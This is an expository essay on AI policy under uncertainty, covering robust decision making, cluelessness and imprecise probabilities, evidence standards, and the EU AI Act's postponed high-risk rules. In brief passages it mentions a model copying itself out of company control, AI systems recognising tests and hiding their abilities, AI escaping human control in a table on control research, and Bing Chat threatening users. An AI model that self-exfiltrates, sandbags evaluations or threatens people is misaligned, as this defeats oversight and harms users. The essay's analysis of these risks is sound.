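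*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply robust decision making to AI developers. Leading developers' safety policies already include adaptive triggers, which require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain abilities. But each company sets and applies its own triggers, usually for one kind of danger at a time. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself. Everyone would be unsure how serious the situation was, and companies and governments might be discussing what to do for the first time.

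Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses to such scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do and at what threshold. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Outside review of the plans could help with disputes like the one over OpenAI's safety plan for GPT-5.3-Codex. But companies might respond by filing vague plans or setting thresholds they never expect to reach. The paper includes no simulation of how often this would defeat the registry's purpose.

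Two proposals on the forum LessWrong would rely more on computer modelling. One outlines a model in which governments, companies and users each follow their own rules, so that researchers can see how they might react to a policy. The other, from 2026, suggests building an open model that policy organisations could adapt, and lists events the model might include, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Its author knew of nobody doing this kind of modelling for AI governance. Both are research plans and have no results yet.

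Laufer and colleagues' simulations of weak safety standards may be the closest to a complete example of this approach. A full application would also compare standards with other policies, use rival models and revise the policies that failed.

### Objections to the method

Critics point out that the results depend on which futures the analysts include. The preferred Colorado plan protects Lake Powell in 58% of the simulated futures, but this doesn't mean it has a 58% chance of working. Adding more dry futures would lower the figure even if the plan and the river stayed the same. In the AI game, if we let the revenue from safety range up to 2.5 instead of 1.5, the share of futures in which the floor backfires falls from 23% to about 12%, but the floor still backfires under the same conditions. The conditions for failure are therefore more reliable than the percentages, as long as the analysts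 have included the factors that matter.

The people who choose the scenarios for testing a policy may have reasons to leave some out. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) describes how the US armed services negotiate an approved set of scenarios for defence planning. Afterwards, nobody wants to add a scenario that might threaten a service's programmes. An AI developer might likewise object to a scenario in which its safeguards fail. One remedy is to let the opponents of each policy add scenarios in which they expect it to do badly.

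Minimax regret also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose we add a subsidy for careful developers to the invented example, with scores of −1, 5, 0 and −2. The subsidy does very well at preventing flight abroad, so the staged rules' regret in that future rises from 2 to 6. Disclosure's largest regret stays at 5, so disclosure now wins. The government wouldn't choose the subsidy, whose largest regret is 7, but adding it reverses the ranking of disclosure and the staged rules even though their effects haven't changed.

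This is a good reason not to rely on minimax regret alone. Analysts can also use a fixed standard, such as never scoring below −1, which the staged rules and disclosure meet whether or not the subsidy is on the list. Adding the subsidy to the list still shows that the staged rules lack a good response to developers moving abroad. The government could add the subsidy to those rules as a measure that starts only if developers begin to leave.

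A deeper objection is that nobody can avoid probabilities entirely. Analysts leave out futures they consider too unlikely, such as one in which all AI research stops tomorrow for no reason. A government that gives every remaining future equal attention may spend a lot to guard against a very improbable one.

Robust decision making can bring probabilities in at the end instead. In the invented example, strict licensing does well with visible danger or skipped checks, and badly with flight abroad or safe AI. Let p be the probability of the first pair, with the two futures in each pair equally likely. The expected scores are:

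strict licensing = 5.5p − 3.5(1 − p)

staged rules = 4p − (1 − p)

disclosure = 1.5p + 0.5(1 − p)

Strict licensing is best if p is above 62.5%, disclosure is best if it is below 37.5%, and the staged rules are best in between. Two people who put p at 40% and 60% can agree on the staged rules without agreeing on p. If one puts it at 20% and the other at 80%, they still disagree about the policy, but they know the disagreement comes from their estimates of p.

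The most serious problem is an error that all the simulations share. If a model assumes that tests reveal dangerous abilities, the staged rules may look robust in 10,000 futures and still fail because AI systems can recognise tests and hide what they can do. More runs would repeat the mistake. Popper warns that even the people who understand a model best gradually stop noticing the assumptions made to keep its calculations manageable. If many organisations adapted the same open model of AI policy, as the LessWrong proposal suggests, they could all make the same mistake.

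Using several models with different assumptions about how the world works reduces this danger. For example, an analyst who tested a minimum safety standard only in Laufer and colleagues' model, or only in Tsoy's, would not learn that it can backfire in one model but not the other.

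## When even the direction of the effect cannot be estimated

If an analyst has no good reason to prefer Laufer and colleagues' model to Tsoy's, they can't tell whether a minimum safety standard will help or backfire, though better data on developers' contracts might settle the question. Some philosophers think almost every attempt to improve the world has a similar problem, and that more data would rarely solve it.

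Their argument starts from the claim that an action's indirect effects can be much larger in total than the effects people can foresee. There are often serious reasons to expect good indirect effects and serious reasons to expect bad ones. Without a principled way to weigh these reasons, nobody knows whether the total is positive or negative. Philosophers call this cluelessness.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

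In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves separates a harmless kind of cluelessness from a troubling one. Suppose helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay changes which child it is. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of the help.

These effects don't cancel out in reality. If an action has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm, their total will typically be about 80 units of good or harm, which easily outweighs one unit of direct benefit.

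Greaves considers this "simple" cluelessness harmless for decisions. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The unforeseeable effects therefore have an expected value of zero, so the decision depends only on the foreseeable benefit. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes the distinction and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves thinks.

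In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to think one option would have much better indirect effects, specific reasons to think it would have much worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children also changes the size of the population, perhaps for generations. There are reasonable arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, but the arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't justify assuming that they exactly balance.

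For many AI policies, we cannot estimate even the direction of the effect if we count all the consequences. Export controls might keep powerful AI away from dangerous actors, but they might also worsen relations between two nuclear powers for decades. The arguments on each side involve different mechanisms, and there is no obvious scale for comparing them.

### Comparing options with imprecise probabilities

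One way to represent this situation is with imprecise probabilities. A person's belief is then the set of all probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out, rather than a single number.

Suppose a testing rule prevents 8 accidents if companies keep up their own checks, and causes 7 if they drop them. Analysts can't agree on the chance that companies will keep up their checks. Some defend two thirds and others one third, and the evidence doesn't favour either:

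optimistic: 2/3 × 8 − 1/3 × 7 = +3

pessimistic: 1/3 × 8 − 2/3 × 7 = −2

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on this problem, counts one option as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability distribution in the set. The testing rule has a higher expected value than doing nothing under one distribution and a lower one under the other, so by this standard it is neither better nor worse.

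The rule and doing nothing aren't equally good either. If they were, any small improvement to the rule would make it better than doing nothing. Suppose an amendment prevents one more accident in every case, so that the scores become +4 and −1. The amended rule is still worse than doing nothing under the pessimistic distribution. Philosophers call such options incomparable.

The rule can still rank some options:

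| Option | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Testing rule | +3 | −2 |
| Amended testing rule | +4 | −1 |
| Reporting rule | +1 | +1 |

The amended testing rule is better than the original, and the reporting rule is better than doing nothing. But the reporting rule isn't better than either testing rule, even though it is the only one of the three that is sure to help in expectation. Someone using minimax regret would pick the amended testing rule here, but DiGiovanni's rule gives no reason to choose between it and the reporting rule.

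It is also unclear what someone may do when options are incomparable. Greaves considers three answers. A liberal principle permits any option that no alternative beats under every distribution, so a legislator choosing between the original testing rule and no rule could choose either. A restrictive principle permits an option only if no alternative beats it under any distribution, which would forbid both here. Under the third principle, which Greaves finds the most promising, it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible.

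### Consequences nobody has thought of

In the testing example, analysts at least knew the two possible outcomes. DiGiovanni argues that people trying to improve the whole future are in a much worse position because they haven't thought of many of the consequences that matter. He calls this unawareness.

Unawareness takes two forms. Some possibilities have never occurred to anyone, and others are known only through vague descriptions, such as "AI takes over", which cover many futures, some of which could be far better than others. Someone who had never heard that advanced AI might escape human control could reasonably want to speed up its development to help with other dangers, but learning of that one possibility could reverse their conclusion.

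People can't assume that the possibilities they have missed resemble the ones they know. They tend to discover possibilities that interest them or that their colleagues discuss, so the known ones may be a biased sample, and nobody knows the direction of the bias. DiGiovanni concludes that the set of reasonable probabilities is so wide that, by his rule, almost no large-scale intervention is better than doing nothing.

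His worked example is research on AI control, which tries to prevent damage from AI systems that people can't trust. He divides the long-term future into four broad possibilities and makes what he calls wild guesses about how the research would change their probabilities. The values are on an arbitrary scale:

| Who shapes the long-term future | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
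|---|---|---|---|
| AI that has escaped human control | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Humans with benevolent values | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Humans with malevolent values | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The two estimates differ only in the value of a future run by benevolent humans. In the second, that value is lower than the value of a future run by AI, perhaps because humans might settle on their values with less reflection than AI would.

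Many people would immediately reject the second estimate. The research also succeeds under both estimates if the aim is to stop AI from taking over, since it lowers that risk by 2 points in each. The reversal comes entirely from a judgement about how good human rule would be.

DiGiovanni is also uncertain about the effect on the risk of takeover. His guesses range from a 2-point fall to a 1-point rise, because control research might make companies complacent or draw people away from more useful work. A safety advocate can't dismiss a possible rise as easily as the low value for human rule, because complacent companies would resemble the hospital whose doctors check less once they trust a certified system.

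### People who think their own safety work may do harm

Some people who fund and do AI safety work have similar doubts. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote that whenever he investigated an AI project for its long-term benefits, he found it nearly as likely to do harm as good. He therefore funded mostly research and training. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund could see strong cases both that like-minded people had been harmful overall and that they had been helpful.

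The best-known statement of this uncertainty comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. He thinks the odds that his work helps are worse than 51 to 49 and get closer to even as people learn of more considerations. He still finds the work exciting and expects it to have a large impact.

The statement has circulated on forums at the top of a list of ways AI safety work could do harm. It probably comes from his 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. About four hours in, the interview has a segment called "How often does AI work backfire?"

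The list's examples include bad regulation, political polarisation and a false sense of security. Its author also blames safety advocates for contributing to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so perhaps speeding up the technology they feared. The author still puts the chance that AI safety work has been good overall at about 60%, but admits that this estimate could easily change.

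None of this amounts to cluelessness in DiGiovanni's sense, because Karnofsky and the list's author both give odds, which are slightly favourable in each case. A policy with near-even odds of helping can still have a large expected benefit. A law with a 51% chance of preventing 10 accidents and a 49% chance of causing 10 prevents a net 0.2 on average. If it prevents 20 when it works, the average rises to 5.3, although the odds that it helps haven't changed.

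In the same interview, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he sees no way to reduce the risk from AI to a low level without government policy. Someone can consistently think both that any particular effort might well backfire and that governments need to act.

### Can people settle on a number anyway?

Many critics reject imprecise probabilities altogether. They argue that a legislator has to vote one way or the other, and each vote amounts to a bet, so it is better to act on one's best estimate, however rough. Forecasters do better than chance on difficult geopolitical questions, so their judgement should be worth something here too.

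DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't provide a reason for any particular choice. The forecasting record is also weaker support than it looks, because it doesn't include forecasts of a policy's effects.

The philosopher Adam Elga has raised a different difficulty. Suppose one bill prevents 15 accidents if developers cooperate with inspectors and causes 10 if they don't, while a second bill causes 10 if they cooperate and prevents 15 if they don't. Together the bills prevent 5 accidents either way. If the chance of cooperation could be anything from one third to two thirds, neither bill alone is better than doing nothing by DiGiovanni's rule. A legislator who considered them one at a time could reject both and give up a guaranteed gain.

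Defenders of imprecise probabilities can answer that the legislator should plan the two votes together. This works when both bills are known in advance, but in politics they often aren't.

One can also accept imprecise probabilities but deny that they are as wide as DiGiovanni thinks. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill wrote in 2021 that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which reducing AI risk saved only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this underestimates how often such efforts might backfire. Neither side has a procedure for measuring how wide the set should be.

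EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (August 2026), which included an essay competition, invited responses to DiGiovanni's series. One selected entry objected that no clear line separates problems people understand well enough to trust their best guess from problems they don't. DiGiovanni puts the line where a comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about details. This principle is reasonable, but people will disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

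### Near-term effects, and the effects of doing nothing

Another reply is to judge a policy by its near-term effects alone. This is easy to defend if the distant effects cancel in expectation, as in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni argues that they don't, because each consequence we discover should change our view of those we haven't discovered, and there is no reason for the result to stay exactly balanced.

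But a legislator doesn't need the distant effects to balance out. Parliaments give health and safety regulators limited aims, and people can judge whether those regulators achieve them. DiGiovanni himself accepts that ordinary decisions, such as how to treat a headache, don't suffer from the problem. A bill to reduce fraud by AI voice cloning over the next five years is closer to these ordinary decisions. Supporters of a bill to prevent human extinction can't avoid the problem as easily, because their aim is closer to deciding the fate of the universe.

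Vague possibilities of harm may also deserve less weight than specific ones. In a forum debate about cluelessness, one participant compared the problem to a firefighter who hesitates to wet a burning wall because anything might happen. On this view, only a comparably strong and specific danger should outweigh a strong and specific benefit, provided people have looked hard for such dangers. The free-riding developer in Laufer and colleagues' model is a specific danger, while the general worry that regulation might have unforeseen consequences is too vague to be one.

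A licensing law could change the next century in ways nobody can predict, but so could the absence of one. DiGiovanni agrees and does not treat inaction as the safe choice. Opponents of a bill therefore can't use cluelessness about its effects as a reason to reject it.

Some critics go further and call the whole argument irrelevant. If it is correct, they argue, no option has better overall consequences, so following one's best estimate loses nothing. If it is wrong, the best estimate is the right guide. This answer is practical, but it assumes that nothing else should guide the choice. Someone persuaded by DiGiovanni might prefer to rely on duties such as honesty, or to put family and neighbours first.

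### Learning and keeping options open

Even if people can't tell whether a policy will help, finding out more before committing to it looks better than chance. In the testing-rule example, suppose a small trial costs the equivalent of one accident and reveals whether companies will drop their own checks. The government then adopts the rule only if they won't:

optimistic: 2/3 × 8 − 1 = +4.3

pessimistic: 1/3 × 8 − 1 = +1.7

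Under each distribution, the trial does better than both doing nothing and adopting the rule immediately, so it is the best of the three options by DiGiovanni's own criterion.

*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* argues that learning is useful for almost any goal, and that there is no obvious reason why it should stop being useful when the goal is to benefit everyone. It also acknowledges that new information can widen a set of probabilities instead of narrowing it, and that some versions of imprecise probability imply that people should sometimes pay to avoid free information.

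DiGiovanni answers that learning also has side effects. People who study an intervention may become attached to it and later carry out something worse than they otherwise would have. If the trial's side effects could be worth anything from −2 to +2, its pessimistic score could fall to −0.3, and it would no longer clearly be better than doing nothing. Muehlhauser's preference for research and training has the same weakness, since people trained in AI safety may end up making AI more capable.

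Side effects that large need some explanation in an ordinary trial of a testing rule, but are easier to imagine in a programme that trains hundreds of researchers.

### How often has the sign really reversed?

Clear cases of a new consideration revealing that a seemingly good project was bad are surprisingly hard to find, although the argument for cluelessness gets much of its force from the idea that this has happened often. One forum user asked for an example in which people had a narrow range of estimates and were confident that something was good, then became equally confident that it was bad.

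The suggested examples were mostly poor. Rescuing the young Hitler from drowning would have been a disaster, but this is a case of simple cluelessness, because nobody had more reason to expect disaster from saving that child than from saving another. Another suggestion was the alchemists who discovered gunpowder while looking for a way to live forever. They could hardly have foreseen modern war, but it isn't clear how confident anyone was that alchemy would benefit the world.

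Early warnings about advanced AI, the most relevant case, may have encouraged the founding of companies that raced to build it. But the user who asked the question thought most people involved had been unsure from the start whether the warnings would help. We also don't know how fast AI would have advanced without them, since other companies might have built similar systems a little later.

The lack of clear reversals is some evidence that careful estimates are more stable than DiGiovanni suggests. It isn't strong evidence, because the total effects of most past projects remain unknown and some reversals may have gone unnoticed.

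### What this changes for a vote on a bill

A legislator who takes the argument seriously still has to vote. It helps most to state which outcome the bill should improve, for whom and by when. Evidence can support or undermine the claim that a bill will reduce serious accidents in this country over ten years, but it may not be able to do so for the claim that the bill will give humanity a better future.

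The legislator can then check whether the bill helps across the whole range of probabilities that informed people defend. The break-even chance for the testing rule is 7/15, or about 47%, which lies inside the disputed range of 33% to 67%. If new evidence raised the bottom of the range above 47%, the legislator could conclude that the rule is better than doing nothing, even if experts still disagreed about the exact figure.

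If the range still includes both benefit and harm, the legislator may be able to change the bill. An amendment that improves the bill under every distribution is worth supporting whether or not the bill as a whole is. For example, if the harm would come mainly from companies dropping their own checks, the bill could require them to keep those checks.

When no amendment settles the matter, a legislator can decide how to vote for other reasons. They might support the bill because it keeps an election promise, or because developers shouldn't expose people to serious risks without their consent. Being unable to estimate the bill's total consequences doesn't weaken these reasons, but they don't show that the bill will make AI safer, and the legislator shouldn't claim they do.

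## How much evidence to require, and how to build policies that produce it

When the evidence on a bill is weak, a legislator can vote on it anyway or wait for better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench a rule that is ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

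Acting early is risky partly because AI changes faster than laws do. Some rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by giving them more computing power when they answer, so those rules can miss models that lawmakers wanted to cover.

Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence either. Developers know what went wrong in their own tests but often don't publish it. Outside researchers can't repeat the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

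### The dispute over standards of proof

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on severe risks from advanced AI, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that lawmakers should require a high standard of evidence of risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse.

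Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence can delay action for decades. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies funded research that cast doubt on the danger, then cited that doubt as a reason to wait. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who had helped run such a campaign as head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

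Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also easier to study than others. Researchers can easily count a model's openly racist statements, but they struggle to measure the subtler associations that remain after developers train those statements away. A good safety record can also mislead people, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

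The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can abuse the demand for proof, but not that everyone who asks for proof is abusing it or that the risks of AI are real. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the warnings proved right. To learn how often a high standard of proof does damage, they would also need cases in which the warnings were wrong. The same problem weakened Tabarrok's use of environmental law as a precedent.

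The two groups' positions are now closer than their rhetoric suggests. In 2025 Bommasani's group, by then 20 people, published more detailed proposals. The group acknowledged what the tobacco and fossil fuel companies had done and recommended policies that would produce evidence, such as testing before release, monitoring for harm after release, and public disclosure of safety practices. It also wanted legal protection for outside researchers. Researchers who try to get round a model's safeguards to test them usually break the developer's terms of use, so they risk losing access or facing legal action. The new article listed several authors' ties to AI companies, after Casper and colleagues had criticised the earlier one for leaving such ties out.

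Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone what they call substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI. But they think limited knowledge is a reason to adopt process regulation, which governs how developers go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation.

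They still disagree about what should count as evidence of danger. Bommasani's group emphasises marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues answer that any estimate of future marginal risk is partly speculation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom requested after his veto, counts simulations, attempts to make models misbehave and the history of other industries as evidence alongside observed harm. This is sensible for catastrophes, because a government that accepts only observed harm can't act until one has happened.

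### Fifteen measures that would produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose 15 process measures, none of which requires lawmakers to agree on which danger is the most serious:

| Purpose | Measures |
|---|---|
| Give the government its own knowledge | An institute that studies risks and tests models; a register of advanced models |
| Make developers describe what they have | Each model's intended uses and basic facts such as its size; security measures; computing power; shutdown procedures |
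| Make developers look for danger | Internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release |
| Let outsiders check | Public access to these documents, with sensitive parts removed; a power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its competitors' |
| Bring other information to light | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

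Most of these measures require documents because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers warn that an engineer's email about a fault can lose the company a court case. If every developer must keep such records, careful developers are no longer at a disadvantage for doing so. When courts can compare the records, a developer whose precautions fall short of its competitors' also faces more legal risk.

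By Casper and colleagues' count, the EU had adopted 14 of the 15 measures at least in part as of February 2025, and the UK had adopted one. No government they examined let courts make the comparison. California's SB 53 has since introduced versions of several of the measures.

Casper and colleagues consider the downside of a register "practically negligible", since at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. That may be true of a register, but some other measures on the list carry greater risks. In New York, the fear of discrimination cases gave employers a reason to keep their audits secret, and the power to compare documents in court could similarly encourage developers to write vague ones. These risks are a much stronger reason to design the measures carefully than to do without them.

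### Two ways to be wrong

A legislature can err by passing a harmful rule or by blocking a helpful one. If it demands more proof, it will pass fewer harmful rules but also fewer helpful ones. The right standard of proof therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Suppose lawmakers consider 200 proposals over several years. Half would each prevent 10 accidents over a decade, and the other half would cause accidents. Under a strict standard of proof, lawmakers pass 40 of the helpful proposals and 5 of the harmful ones. Under a lenient standard, they pass 80 and 30. The net number of accidents prevented is:

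| Accidents that each harmful rule causes | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 350 | 500 |
| 40 | 200 | −400 |
| 40 over ten years, but lawmakers repeal the rule after two | 360 | 560 |

The lenient standard lets through 40 additional helpful rules, which together prevent 400 accidents, and 25 additional harmful ones. It is the better choice if the harmful rules cause fewer than 16 accidents each on average (400 / 25).

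The last row shows why it matters whether lawmakers can undo a rule. If the harm builds up evenly, a rule that lasts two years instead of ten causes 8 accidents instead of 40, and the lenient standard becomes better again. Lawmakers can therefore accept weaker evidence for a reporting duty they could drop next year than for a national pause that might send researchers abroad permanently.

But this works only if lawmakers can tell which rules are harmful and are willing to repeal them. A review after two years would have missed the harm from the hypothetical testing rule in the first section. Blocking a helpful rule can also have irreversible effects. For example, model weights can't be recalled once they are published.

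### Features that make a rule's effect measurable

A legislature can make mistakes easier to find by planning the evaluation when it writes the rule.

The easiest precaution is to record conditions before a policy starts. Researchers could study Italian programmers during the ChatGPT ban because GitHub already kept records of their work, but they had no comparable record of how safe Italians' personal data was. Before a testing rule starts, a regulator could run the same tests on every model the rule will cover. But companies often change their behaviour as soon as they expect a law. Suppose incidents fall from 50 to 40 a year while companies prepare for a rule, and to 35 once it applies. An evaluator who starts counting when incidents are already down to 40 will credit the rule with preventing 5 incidents a year instead of 15.

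Lawmakers can also write down in advance which results would count as success or failure. Otherwise a rule's supporters can search the data until they find something that improved. Medicine offers some evidence that committing in advance matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute and found that 17 of the 30 published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 trials reported such a benefit, though other changes over the same period may have contributed to the drop. In AI, the criteria can also go out of date. A target for chatbots' errors, for example, may be of little use for judging agents that act for days without supervision.

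Staggering a policy's start dates creates a comparison group. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission lifted a restriction on short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall, for about a third of 3,000 large companies. It chose them by ranking the shares by trading volume and taking every third one. Comparisons with the remaining shares showed little harm, and in 2007 the commission abolished the restriction for all of them. But the trial took place in a calm market, and after the financial crisis the commission brought back a milder restriction. A trial of an AI rule in a quiet period could miss what happens in an emergency.

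There are also very few leading AI developers. If three of six developers start first, there are 20 ways to choose them, so even if the rule does nothing, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the early starters will end up with the three best safety records. Staggering works much better for rules on hospitals, banks or employers that use AI, because there are thousands of them.

Random inspections have the same advantage. California's workplace safety agency used to choose some of its inspections at random in dangerous industries. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%, with no sign of job losses. If New York City inspected a random sample of employers, it could estimate how many use hiring algorithms without the required audit, which outsiders can't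 see. Comparing inspected employers with uninspected ones would still miss part of the law's effect, because the possibility of an inspection may improve behavior in both groups.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with looser rules, so they can find problems while few people are using it. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. Economists later found that companies that entered it raised about 15% more capital, but that doesn't show whether their customers were safer. EU countries should each have at least one AI sandbox by August 2027. Companies apply to join sandboxes and know the regulator is watching, so results there may look better than results elsewhere.

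A review date requires a government to examine a law's results, and a sunset clause ends the law unless the legislature renews it. Scotland used both when it set a minimum price for alcohol in 2018. Ministers had to report on the effects after five years, and the law would lapse after six. Researchers compared Scotland with England, which had no minimum price, and estimated that the policy had reduced deaths caused entirely by alcohol by 13.4%. In 2024 the Scottish Parliament kept the law and raised the minimum price from 50p to 65p per unit.

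A sunset clause can also end a law that works, because its opponents only have to block the renewal. Companies that expect a rule to lapse may do only the minimum to comply, so an evaluation would understate what a permanent rule would achieve.

### The EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants and AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties:

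| | Original start | New start | Time in force before the August 2028 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 8 months instead of 24 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | None instead of 12 months |

The EU's reasons were that companies were still waiting for technical standards on how to comply, and that many countries had not set up authorities to enforce the law. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first finished standard came out in October 2026, two months after the duties were originally due to begin.

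The delay could help an evaluation. If the rules had started without standards or inspectors, poor results might have reflected the resulting confusion rather than the rules. Researchers also have 16 more months to record how hiring systems perform before the duties apply. Their baseline will be imperfect because some companies had already prepared for August 2026, and others may have stopped preparing when a delay became likely.

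The EU moved the start dates of the AI Act's high-risk rules but not the dates of its reviews. The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out yearly checks of the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and a review by 2 August 2028 of matters such as how well supervision works. By then the rules will have covered hiring systems for eight months, and the rules for products will start that same day. A broader report on the whole law is due a year later. The Commission will probably learn more from the 2028 review about companies' preparations than about any reduction in harm.

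An exemption for older systems may cause more serious trouble. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of it. Companies can choose whether to release a system before or after that date, so comparing old systems outside the rules with new ones inside them is less reliable than it looks.

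Suppose developers would normally launch 100 hiring systems in the year before the date and 100 in the year after. In each year, half are cautious systems that cause 2 incidents each and half are risky ones that cause 6. To avoid the rules, developers move 30 of the risky launches from the second year to the first. The systems launched before the date then cause about 4.5 incidents each, while those launched after it cause about 3.1. The rules appear to have cut incidents per system by about 30%, although the total number of incidents hasn't changed.

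The exemption could make the rules backfire. A developer that redesigns an old system to make it safer may have to meet every high-risk requirement, so it may leave the system alone. The US Clean Air Act created a similar incentive to keep old power plants running by sparing them from its strictest standards until their owners made major changes. To detect this effect in the EU, an evaluator could check whether developers update exempt systems less often than before. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are redesigned.

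The amendment also replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring AI systems after release with a voluntary one, which the Commission will publish by September 2027. This lets companies fit the monitoring to their own products, but if each counts problems differently, nobody can add up the results.

The Commission first proposed a trigger instead of fixed dates, according to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the dates the EU eventually adopted. Fixed dates are easier for evaluators, who know when they must finish collecting their baseline, but the duties could begin with some standards still missing.

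Critics attacked the delay from both sides. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi called it a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU only bought time and left those demands in place. Neither side can cite measured effects of the high-risk duties, because the duties have never applied.

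### Whether governments act on the results

A good evaluation is useful only if it can change a decision, and often it doesn't. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Love's study of 854 US federal rules. When agencies mentioned a public comment in explaining a rule, they left the rule's binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love thinks agencies often discuss comments to protect themselves in court. The unchanged text doesn't prove that agencies ignored the evidence, since some comments may have supported the rule as it stood.

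Politics also affects which evidence people use. Another study that Tran and colleagues cite looked at the research that US congressional committees and think tanks relied on. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both political sides.

Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This somewhat eases the worry, shared by Casper and colleagues, that industry will dominate the evidence. But companies can also influence officials in private meetings, and a university's comment may cite research that a company paid for.

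Scotland's alcohol law and the US trial of short selling show that evaluations can change policy, but both are hand-picked successes. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos provide a better guide to how often this happens. They followed up 73 experiments in which 30 US cities had tested changes to their messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases, and stronger results made adoption little more likely. Whether the city was already sending the message mattered much more. Cities adopted the change in 67% of cases when the message already existed, compared with 12% when it was new. These changes were cheap and few people had reason to oppose them, so the record for AI rules could easily be worse.

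Pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat is a closer parallel to AI audits. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, as employers do under New York's hiring law. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid them from a central fund. The regulator also rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on soot and dust, when 59% did. The randomly assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. The regulator later made random assignment part of its rules.

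In Gujarat and in the short-selling trial, the agency that could change the rule helped run the test. In Scotland, the sunset clause forced a vote soon after the results. Without such a commitment, governments may skip the evidence when they are in a hurry. The European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission prepared several "urgent" proposals on other subjects, after complaints that it had not assessed their impact. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, made a similar complaint about the package that included the AI Act's delay.

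Evaluators could time their findings to the AI Act's yearly checks, when the Commission decides whether to propose changes to the list of high-risk uses. For example, figures on harm from hiring systems could inform that decision if they arrived in time.
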